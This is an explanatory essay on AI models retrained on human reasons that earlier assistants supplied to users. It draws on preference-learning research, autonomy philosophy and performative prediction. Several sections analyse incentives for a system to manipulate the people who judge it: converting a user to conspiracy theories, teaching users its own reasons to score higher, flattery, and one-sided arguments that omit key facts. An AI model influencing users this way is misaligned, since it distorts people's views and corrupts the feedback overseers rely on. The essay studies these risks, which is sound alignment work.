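# Circularity when AI learns from human reasons it has itself shaped

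## How an AI comes to learn from reasons it supplied

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers, and train it further to make answers of the kind those people preferred more likely. Some developers also collect people's reasons for their judgments. A *stated reason* is a consideration that a person gives in words for a judgment or choice. For example, someone might favour a queue because "it treats everyone the same".

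The people who give these reasons also get arguments from AI assistants. A person may adopt one of these arguments (*uptake*) and later give it as their own, often in new words (a *restated reason*). If a developer then collects the restated reason as human evidence and trains on it, the next model learns from people an argument that an earlier model gave them. Agreement between the model and the public then looks like confirmation, although some of it exists because an earlier model supplied the argument. Anyone who wants to use such reasons as training data has to work out how much of the agreement arose this way, and whether that matters.

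### Why developers want reasons as well as verdicts

The usual way of training on human judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with comparisons. An annotator, usually someone paid to judge model output, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out a basic weakness of this format, which is that a comparison shows which response is better but not why. The annotator may have weighed helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, but the model receives one signal for the whole mixture, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, say this signal provides a single bit of information per response.

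A *reward model* turns these comparisons into a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses so that the preferred one scores higher. The standard formula for the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(s_A − s_B), where s is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with. *Retraining* repeats the process on fresh data, which people produce after using the current version. The pace varies widely: Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described the usual practice as a new model every few months, trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's own coding model, Composer, can change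 as often as every five hours, though it is trained on how users respond to its work and not on the reasons they state.

The comparison doesn't record the annotator's reason, so a model that judges responses can reach the right verdict for reasons no annotator had. Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team measured this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). They broke annotators' written reasons into separate points and counted how many of those points each of 19 language models named when it judged the same responses. One task asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the same response as the human experts. o3's reasons covered three of the experts' four points, including the missing product name and the broken length limit. o3-mini's reasons were about labels and emojis and covered none of the four.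 Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The team then trained a judging model with a reward that multiplies agreement on the verdict by agreement on the reasons, so a correct verdict with none of the human reasons gets no reward. The share of human reasons recovered rose from 25% to 37%, and the model beat versions trained on verdicts alone by 3% and 7% on two standard tests.

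Developers also hope that reasons will carry over to new cases. If people favour a lottery for hospital beds, knowing that they favour it because it gives equal chances makes it easier to judge what they would want for school places. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained two models on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, in one case by the value of affordability and in the other by pro-American values. They then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each model generalised in line with the value in its documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for conduct. Training on cases close to a test of misbehaviour improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, while training on documents that explain how Claude should act, and why, helped in very different situations. In both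 experiments the explanations came from the developer. These results show that reasons can change how a model behaves, which makes it more important to know where the reasons came from.

### How stated reasons reach a model

The best-documented route is through annotators' rationales. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public set of over 40,000 comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators took part, three to five of them judged each pair, and each added a justification of 10 to 50 words. The rules allowed internet search but prohibited AI tools. Annotators could still repeat an argument they had picked up from an assistant a month earlier, because the ban applied only while they were working. The Qwen team took its human reasons from the HelpSteer3 data, and its method rewards a model for naming the points that people named,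 so it would directly reward a model for giving a reason that an annotator had repeated from an assistant. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) used rationales differently in a smaller experiment, where adding an explanation to each preference pair let models of up to 8 billion parameters learn more from the same data.

Written feedback on a single response is a looser form of the same thing. Developers can train on the prompt, critique and revised response together, or on the revision alone. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods on a scale from the full critique down to a single number. It also warns that a model that takes in whole critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong, a risk that is relevant to restated reasons. Training on written feedback is also documented, mainly in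 research.

When the public gives input on the rules for AI, people's reasons shape a document, which then shapes the model. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model-written responses to contested prompts and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, and the company adopted some of the changes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further and trained a model on rules drawn from public input.

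Consultations of this kind can supply reasons to participants. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released criteria for good answers collected from the same pool of participants. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria and could add their own. The researchers acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have anchored what people wrote. CoVal is an experimental dataset that could be used in training, though no such use is documented. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had AI agents interview people and argue on their behalf in a study with 746 participants. The participants' policy views moved during the exercise, and moved more when they debated with AI agents directly than when an agent represented them.

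User conversations are the largest potential source and the least clear. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a comparable setting for Claude's consumer plans. In these documents, neither company specifies which parts of a conversation become a training signal. Researchers have shown that users' replies can serve as one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares how likely each word of a response is before and after the model is given the user's follow-up, and penalizes the words the follow-up makes less likely.

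Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined over a million ChatGPT conversations and classed 26.5% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. Most such feedback is a request, for example for more detail or statistics, rather than a reason for a moral or political judgment. So training on conversations and methods for learning from users' messages are both documented, but it is only a possibility that a developer picks out users' reasons and treats them as evidence of what people think.

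The way that study prepared its data shows how easily the history of a reason gets lost. The team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by another model, Llama, because they did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's output. The users had been answering ChatGPT, so the new record pairs their messages with replies they never saw.

### The circle

These practices are enough to make an AI learn from reasons it supplied. For example, a developer might want to know whether people think a hospital should give scarce beds by lottery, and why.

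1. The assistant offers an argument. A user asks about the shortage of beds, and the reply includes the point that a lottery gives every patient an equal chance.
2. The user adopts it. The point seems right, and it stays with them after the conversation.
3. The user restates it. Some weeks later, in answer to the developer's question, they write that nobody should have better odds than the person in the next bed.
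4. The developer collects the statement as human evidence. The record holds a verdict, a reason and the fact that a person wrote them. It does not hold the earlier conversation.
5. The developer trains the next model on it. That model becomes more likely to offer equal chances as an argument, or to score answers that contain it highly, and the next user meets the argument at step 1.

The mistake occurs at step 4, where the developer treats the statement as independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same error in training on human preferences, and adds that users make a matching one when they treat the assistant as an objective third party. Each side then counts its own earlier opinion again when the other repeats it. The practices described above support steps 4 and 5, and experiments in which AI systems influenced what people wrote or believed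 support steps 2 and 3. None of this establishes how often a single reason goes through every step.

The circle can form even when everyone writes carefully and in good faith. A filter that removes machine-written text leaves the statement in place, because a person wrote it and may well mean it. The circle also differs from alignment tampering, in which annotators reward a model's bias because it comes with better answers. In the circle, the AI influences how people explain their own judgments.

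### What a restated reason might be

A user who writes "equal chances" after talking to an assistant may have always thought that no patient's life counts for more than another's, and only learned a neater way to say it. This is *borrowed wording*, in which a user takes a phrase from the assistant to express a reason they already had. An analyst who counts phrases will see AI influence here, but one who counts the underlying considerations won't.

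Another user had never thought about equal chances but accepted the point when the assistant raised it, as they might have if a friend had. The assistant brought a *consideration to mind*. The user may have forgotten it by next month, or may think of a different one when the question is worded differently. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research in which people form preferences on the spot. In the best-known example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference is already an intervention in it. A questionnaire that doesn't involve AI also brings considerations to mind, so an "unaided" answer is one given without AI but still subject to influence.

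A third possibility is a *changed conviction*. A user who believed that beds should go to the sickest patients comes to favour a lottery, still favours it a year later and applies the same view to school places. If the AI has caused a lasting change in what the person wants or values, that change is a *preference shift*. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing training methods model human preferences with a single fixed reward function, although AI systems can change those preferences. A changed conviction therefore enters the data as though the person had always held it.

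The three users may type the same sentence, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a record of what they thought before the conversation or their answer to the same question much later.

### The illustration in numbers

Four quantities describe how the assistant's arguments show up in the data. The figures for the hospital question are invented.

The *unaided share*, b, is the share of people who would cite a given reason without AI exposure. For equal chances it is 20%. The *supply rate*, a, is the share of conversations in which the assistant offers that reason, here 70%. The *observed share*, r, is the share of people who cite the reason in the data the developer actually collects. The *influence weight*, k, is how far the observed share follows the supply rate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Together they give

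r = (1 − k)b + ka

With k = 0.5, the observed share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%, more than twice the unaided share. It would be 20% with k = 0 and 70% with k = 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 users. Half answer as they would have without AI, and 100 of those 500 cite equal chances. The other half give that reason whenever their conversation contained it and otherwise leave it out, which adds 350, for a total of 450. This reading assumes that the assistant offers the argument regardless of what the user already thinks, which a real assistant may not do. It also implies that an assistant can make a reason less common. If the assistant offered equal chances in only 5% of conversations, the observed share would fall to 12.5%, below the unaided 20%, because other arguments would crowd it out. Whether people really drop reasons that an assistant doesn't mention is an empirical question, and using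 a single k for everyone is a simplification.

The observed share counts everybody who cites the reason, so k includes both people whose convictions have changed and people who had merely not thought of the point before. The developer also can't determine the unaided share from the data. This assistant would produce an observed share of 45% with b = 20% and k = 0.5, but so would an assistant with no influence if 45% of people already held the reason. If the developer trains on the 45% without adjusting it, the next model's supply rate will probably change, and the next round of data with it. Researchers study this dependence as *performative prediction*, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict.

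## Deciding which AI influence makes a stated reason unreliable as evidence

In the hospital example, 45% of people cited equal chances, although only 20% would have done so without AI. Whether the extra 25 points are an error depends on what the developer wants the data to measure.

Two users help test the possible answers. Ines used to think that a hospital should give scarce beds to patients in order of arrival. The assistant pointed out that this favours people who live nearby or have someone to drive them, while a lottery among equally sick patients gives each the same chance. She had never considered this. She looked for a flaw, found none and changed her mind. Tom had no firm view. The assistant gave him four true points in favour of a lottery: it gives everyone an equal chance, it is quick, staff can't favour their friends and patients can't cheat. It did not mention that a simple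 lottery can give the last bed to someone who would recover at home while another patient dies for lack of it. Tom would have rejected the lottery if he had thought of that. Some weeks later, both write that everyone should have the same chance.

### What the data should represent

One possible aim, the *unaided* target, is to represent what people would say without AI. The best argument for it is that a model meant to learn human values needs a source other than itself. A developer can't check the assistant's arguments against human opinion if the assistant produced that opinion. The unaided target also doesn't require the developer to judge which arguments were good, so the developer's own views have less influence.

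The unaided target rightly excludes Tom's reason, but it also excludes Ines's. The developer would be training on her old view about order of arrival, which she now thinks is a mistake. Other influences can still shape an unaided answer, including friends who use assistants themselves. For someone who has used AI since school, the unaided answer is hypothetical, because it would come from a version of them who grew up without AI.

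The *current* target is what people say now, whatever caused it. One argument for it is that people's present selves have to live with decisions, and their present views include everything they have learned. A developer who discounts a sincere statement because of where it came from is overruling people about their own values. It is also the only target that a questionnaire measures directly. It treats Ines correctly, but it also counts Tom's reason in full, so whoever decides which points the assistant leaves out can change what the data show about people's values.

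Under the *informed* target, the data represent what people would endorse after learning how they came to hold their reasons. This is the only target that treats Ines and Tom differently. It keeps Ines's reason because she already knows that the point about travel came from an assistant and still thinks it is right. It drops Tom's because he withdraws it once he sees what the assistant left out.

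This test is harder to apply than it sounds, because the result depends on what Tom learns. If he hears only that an AI gave him the reason, he will probably keep it, since everything the AI told him was true. He also needs to know what the AI left out, so someone has to decide which omissions matter, and explaining them to him could influence him again. The test can also err in the other direction, because a user who distrusts AI might drop a sound reason on learning its source.

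The right target therefore depends on the use. A developer needs current reasons to predict how today's users will react to an answer, and unaided reasons to claim that people agree with the model independently. For deciding what a model should treat as a good reason, the informed target has the strongest case, despite its difficulties.

### Influence and independence

People learn most of their reasons from someone else. A medical student who learns from a lecturer why antibiotics don't work against viruses has a good reason not to prescribe them for a cold, and learning it from the lecturer doesn't make it any worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) says that everyone acts under influences they did not choose, and that the hard question is which of these undermine self-government. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) likewise starts from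 the observation that no person is self-made. If outside influence alone discredited a reason, there would be no human reasons left to train AI on.

Suppose the medical school checks whether the lecturer is right by asking 200 of the lecturer's students, and they all agree. Their answers may be sincere and correct, but they add almost no evidence beyond the lecturer's own word, because the students would have said the same if the lecturer had been wrong. An answer is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A developer who polls users to find out whether the assistant's reasons match human values may have the same problem.

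Under the formula r = (1 − k)b + ka, the assistant's influence weakens the evidence by multiplying the gap between any two possible values of b by 1 − k. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the unaided share of people who cite equal chances is 20% or 40%. Without influence, the observed share will be 20% in one case and 40% in the other. With a supply rate of 70% and k = 0.5, it will be 45% or 55%. Because the gap is now 10 points instead of 20, the developer needs about five times as many answers to tell the two cases apart with the same confidence, even if it knows a and k exactly. With k = 1, the observed share is 70% in both cases, and no number of answers can distinguish them. The calculation is the same whether the assistant's arguments are good or bad.

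The students are an extreme case because they had no way of checking what they heard. Ines could check the assistant's argument for herself. If she would have rejected a weak argument, her accepting this one is evidence about her own views, for example that she doesn't think where someone lives should decide whether they get a bed. Her statement is therefore reasonable evidence that the argument persuades people who examine it. It is not evidence that people arrive at the argument by themselves, so a developer who uses it as independent support for the assistant is counting the assistant's argument twice.

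For any restated reason, we can ask separately whether the person would stand by it and whether it adds anything to what the assistant had already said. Ines would probably stand by her reason, but it adds little. Tom probably would not stand by his, and it also adds little.

### What makes a reason someone's own

Philosophers of personal autonomy have asked for decades whether people's attitudes are really their own. Historical accounts hold that this depends partly on how a person came to have an attitude, not only on how well it fits with the rest of their mind. Christman supports this view by arguing that someone could be conditioned so thoroughly that all their desires fit together but were still the conditioner's work.

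Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

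The original article mainly concerned desires and left open whether the model applied to beliefs. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman called the focus on desires too narrow and hoped that the model would also apply to values, character traits and many other psychological states. Applying it to reasons is only a small extension.

Ines meets all three conditions. She was watching her own view change and saw nothing to resist. Tom's case is harder to judge. Nothing stopped him from reflecting, and he was rational about the points he had, but the conditions also require that he would not have resisted if he had paid attention to the process. He would have resisted if paying attention includes noticing that he had heard only one side, but not if it only means noticing that a list of points was persuading him. The conditions don't specify how much of the process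 a person has to see, and with AI influence that may be the main thing in dispute.

Mele notes that the third condition requires rationality only in reflection on how the desire arose, so it misses the case of someone who acquires a desire sensibly but holds on to it irrationally. In correspondence, Christman agreed that present rationality should count too, which Mele thought a promising step. This matters for restated reasons because months can pass between the conversation and the questionnaire. If the hospital starts sending free transport to every patient in the meantime, Ines's objection to order of arrival loses much of its force, but she might keep repeating it.

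In later work, Mele concentrated on influences that bypass a person's capacity to assess their own values. In one case, two fathers, Pat and Paul, both decide to pay for a daughter's college education out of the same concern for her. Pat's values developed in the ordinary way, while Paul's came from a process that bypassed his capacity to assess them. Paul embraces his new values wholeheartedly when he reflects on them, so asking him would not reveal the difference. An assistant's arguments rarely bypass judgment in this way. Tom did use his judgment, on incomplete material, so he would probably pass a test designed for cases like Paul's. A developer needs a stricter standard for evidence than these philosophers need for autonomy.

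Christman also discusses a test by the philosopher Robert Young that closely resembles the informed target. Young considers a person autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning what process produced it. Christman objects that severe conditioning could control that identification too, so the person would still identify with the desire even after learning everything about its source. The informed target has the same weakness. It works for Tom because the influence on him was mild enough for learning one missing fact to undo it.

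A different line of work begins with *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983, reissued 2016), which describes adaptive preference formation. People adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, because it results from his expecting not to get them. Yet a policy judged only by whether it satisfies people's wants could keep the grapes from him without counting this as a loss, since he doesn't want them.

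People may adapt their reasons in a similar way. If they keep hearing the same few considerations from an assistant, they may come to see these as the ones that matter, and a survey would then find that the assistant covers everything people care about. The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt infinitely and whatever we do will satisfy them. This corresponds to k = 1, where any assistant appears to agree with the public.

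Elster defined autonomy only as "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing desires that arose in irrational ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this doesn't explain why adaptive preferences are bad. Colburn argues that they are bad because they involve *covert influence*, which explains a person's attitude but would stop explaining it if the person knew about it. In one example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, and people in the audience come to want ice cream. They can't both know that the adverts are the only reason they want it and go on wanting it for that reason. Once they know, they either find a reason of their own or come to regard the desire as an unwanted craving.

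This test separates the two users better than Christman's conditions do. Ines can say "the assistant pointed out the problem with travel, and it was right", and that still explains her view. Tom's view depends on his not knowing that something important was missing from the list. It would be different if he had asked for the strongest case for a lottery, because then he would have known that the list was one-sided. Colburn's test also has the advantage that it doesn't require people to have traced their reasons in advance, since few people remember where they first heard an argument.

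### When an AI can change the person who judges it

These accounts are about whether a person's attitude is their own. A developer also needs a rule for what to reward that works even when the system can change the people whose approval it learns from. Carroll and colleagues provide a formal way to compare such rules.

The starting point is the Markov Decision Process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The aim is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. Using a single R assumes that the person's standards never change.

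A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set Θ of *cognitive states*, each of which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step may score well under one state and badly under another. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change both the world and the person. If no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to choose which states' standards to use.

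Their main example is Bob, who can be in a natural or an influenced state. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Natural Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100, while influenced Bob rates doing nothing at −100 and the conspiracy theories at 100.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's standards at the time. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Showing him the theories also scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, but not over two. A theorem in the paper generalises this result to a class of simple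 cases in which influence is irreversible. In these cases, if the person's long-run average evaluation is higher after influence than it could be without it, influence becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead.

Existing methods contain an unstated choice about whose standards count. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to scoring each step by the user's standards at the time. RLHF for language models is more like scoring the whole interaction by the person's standards at the end, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Without special measures, this can reward a model for flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. A third approach learns a person's standards once and then optimises for them, which can keep the system tied to whatever the person thought at that moment. Periodic retraining doesn't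 necessarily fix this, since someone whom the system has kept in the influenced state may ask to stay there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step, as he is then | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
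| Final reward | Bob at the end, looking back | Influences him, even with only one step | Ignores objections he had earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Preserves whichever state he starts in | Locks in early views, and can still cause influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving people's views, and can still cause influence |
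| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter his development | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, one step at a time | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps influenced Bob influenced | Misses long-term harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob whom the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to know which version is correct |
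| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, who must all find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

An AI assistant scored by a fixed standard can still influence people. Suppose Derek wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By his initial standards, the best thing the assistant can do is push him into poetry and keep him there, even though becoming a poet changes him and he finds that he dislikes the life. Natural shifts reward, which uses the standards he would have had without the assistant, gives the same result because he would have kept his ambition.

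Under the myopic notion, a system looks only one step ahead, so it will choose clickbait, which pleases users at first and later makes them lose trust in the recommendations. ParetoUD ("Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable") requires the system to consider only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction, and to choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This avoids harm by any version's standards, but it also lets a single dissenting version veto any action, even one that the person would later be grateful for.

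The three targets for training data have close counterparts in the table. The unaided target is like natural shifts reward, and loses Ines's improvement for the same reason. The current target resembles final reward when developers collect reasons after the conversation. The informed target is a kind of privileged reward that favours the version of the person who knows how they came to think as they do. The comparison is approximate, but it suggests that developers will have to judge which influences are acceptable whichever target they choose.

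Carroll and colleagues make this point with another example. Diana is scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, so the difference can't come from the formal structure.

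Unlike a preference, a reason has content that someone can examine. Ines's claim that order of arrival favours people who live nearby is either true or false of a particular hospital, whatever she or the assistant thinks. Carroll and colleagues allow for something like this. They say it seems strange to treat a change in belief as a change in a person's reward function, and they mention scoring steps by what the person would say with correct beliefs. Tom's case shows that correct beliefs are not enough, because all of his were correct but he lacked the relevant fact.

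A reason can also change while the preference stays the same. Suppose a user has always favoured allocating hospital beds by lottery because she thinks doctors give them to patients who argue well. After talking to an assistant, she still favours the lottery but now cites equal chances. A developer who collects only verdicts will see no change, but one who collects reasons will record the assistant's argument as hers, so the data will be wrong about why she favours the lottery. Earlier work proposed penalising recommender systems for shifting users' preferences, but that penalty would not apply here because her preference did not change.

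The incentive in Bob's example can also arise with reasons. Suppose a training method gives an assistant one point whenever its answer names a reason that the user would cite. If the assistant guesses her existing reasons correctly half the time, it will score about five points over ten answers. If it gives "equal chances" as the reason every time and she adopts that reason after the first answer, it will score nine. Training would favour teaching people the assistant's reasons over learning theirs. This incentive arises only if training rewards the whole series of answers. A method like the Qwen team's, which rewards a model for matching a fixed set of annotators' reasons, doesn't create it because the annotators have already written their reasons. Such a method can still pass on reasons that the annotators restated from an AI.

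### Whether AI-supplied arguments improve judgment

The case for keeping Ines's reason assumes that arguments from an AI can leave people better informed. The evidence for this is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on whether people hear more than one side.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that have correct answers. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. In the basic debate condition, participants chose which of two statements was correct and rated their confidence. They then read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The researchers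 balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be chance. This one-sided adviser resembles Tom's assistant. The researchers assigned it each of the two statements in separate runs, so it argued for the false one about half the time. Its help in some conversations could have cancelled out its harm in others, so the flat average doesn't show that people ignored it.

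The gain from debate was also limited. Participants chose between two options, so guessing would be right half of the time, and their final accuracy was less than eight percentage points above that. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic, to test whether they had learned something more general. Their accuracy on that question was 58.4%, almost the same as in the basic condition but not reliably better than chance.

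People's more confident answers were more often right. Across the debate and group discussion conditions combined, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when the researchers kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's answers also helped. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Perhaps two-sided argument helps most when people then judge for themselves.

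Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had similarly mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't see in full. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. When the debaters had no such extra access, judges who read debates were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered without reading one.

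The experiments all concern factual questions, but a view about hospital beds can't be scored against an agreed answer. About moral and political reasons, they support only the more limited conclusion that a reason someone keeps after hearing the best case against it is better evidence of what they would endorse than a reason they took from a one-sided list. Ines's reason would count as better evidence in this sense because she looked for objections, even though nobody supplied them, but that doesn't make it any more independent of the assistant.

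The results are less encouraging when AI models judge which reasons survive a debate, as a developer might have them do to save money. Among models with no instruction about what to believe, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false general beliefs and put them in panels of three. A judge who was alone in holding the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong view adopted the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas reversed this pattern, although with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel was not statistically significant.

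## Working out what repeated retraining settles on

If a developer trains the next assistant on the 45% of people who cited equal chances, that assistant will offer that argument less often than the old one did, and people's answers will change again. The first round's error is a much smaller problem if later rounds remove it than if they preserve or increase it. The outcome depends on how people respond to the assistant and how their answers are used in training.

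### Models that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) begin with the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They ask what happens when someone keeps retraining a model whose predictions affect outcomes in this way.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers. The hospital example has only one, the supply rate a.

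- The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that appear when model θ is in use. In the example, each data point y is 1 if a person cites equal chances and 0 if not, and the probability of a 1 is r = (1 − k)b + ka.
- The *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ fits a data point z. Half the squared error, ½(y − a)², will do for the example.
- The *performative risk* PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)] is a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

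A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data from its deployment better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

Here argmin means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest of all:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

A developer can check stability by comparing models on one fixed set of data, but checking optimality requires comparing models that are each tested on the data they would themselves produce.

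Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that results from deploying the previous one: θ(t+1) = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ(t))}[ℓ(z; θ)], where t is the round number. Whether this converges depends on three constants.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data change when the model does. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between data sets is the earth mover's distance, which for yes-or-no answers is simply the difference between the two shares of yes.
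- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or a data point changes.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more sharply the data single out one best model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Suppose two developers start with different models. Their data can differ by at most the sensitivity ε times the distance between their models, and their next models can differ by at most β/γ times the difference in their data. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero and both developers converge to the same model.

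In the hospital example, raising the supply rate by 10 points raises the observed share by 10k points, so ε = k. The slope of the loss is a − y, which changes by one unit for each unit of change in a or y, so β = γ = 1. Retraining therefore converges whenever k is below 1.

The theorem gives no guarantee without these conditions. For example, everyone might cite an argument while it is rare but drop it as a cliché once the assistant offers it in half of all conversations. If the first assistant always offers the argument, nobody will cite it, so the next assistant will never offer it. Everyone will then cite it again, and the supply rate will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

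### Copying what people say

Under squared error, the supply rate that best fits a set of answers is their average. Each new assistant therefore copies the last observed share, so a(t+1) = r(t). With a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the observed share is 0.45 in the first round, 0.325 in the second and 0.2625 in the third, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. The error halves each round because people's own views enter the data directly every time, while the first assistant's influence reaches later rounds only through the assistants trained after it.

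The process takes much longer when k is higher. Four rounds of retraining bring the supply rate within five percentage points of the unaided share at k = 0.5, but it takes 22 rounds at k = 0.9. A developer who releases a new model every three months would need more than five years for 22 rounds. One who retrains every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need less than five days if people's answers changed as quickly as the model.

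The developer would also see little sign of a problem. At k = 0.9, an assistant that offers equal chances in 70% of conversations produces an observed share of 65%, so the model appears to be within five points of the public when it is actually off by 50. In general, the visible gap is (1 − k) times the true gap. At k = 1 the visible gap is zero, and the observed share matches whatever rate the assistant supplies. With a finite number of answers, however, that rate would not stay fixed. If the developer collects 1,000 answers per round, chance moves it by about one and a half points each time, until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

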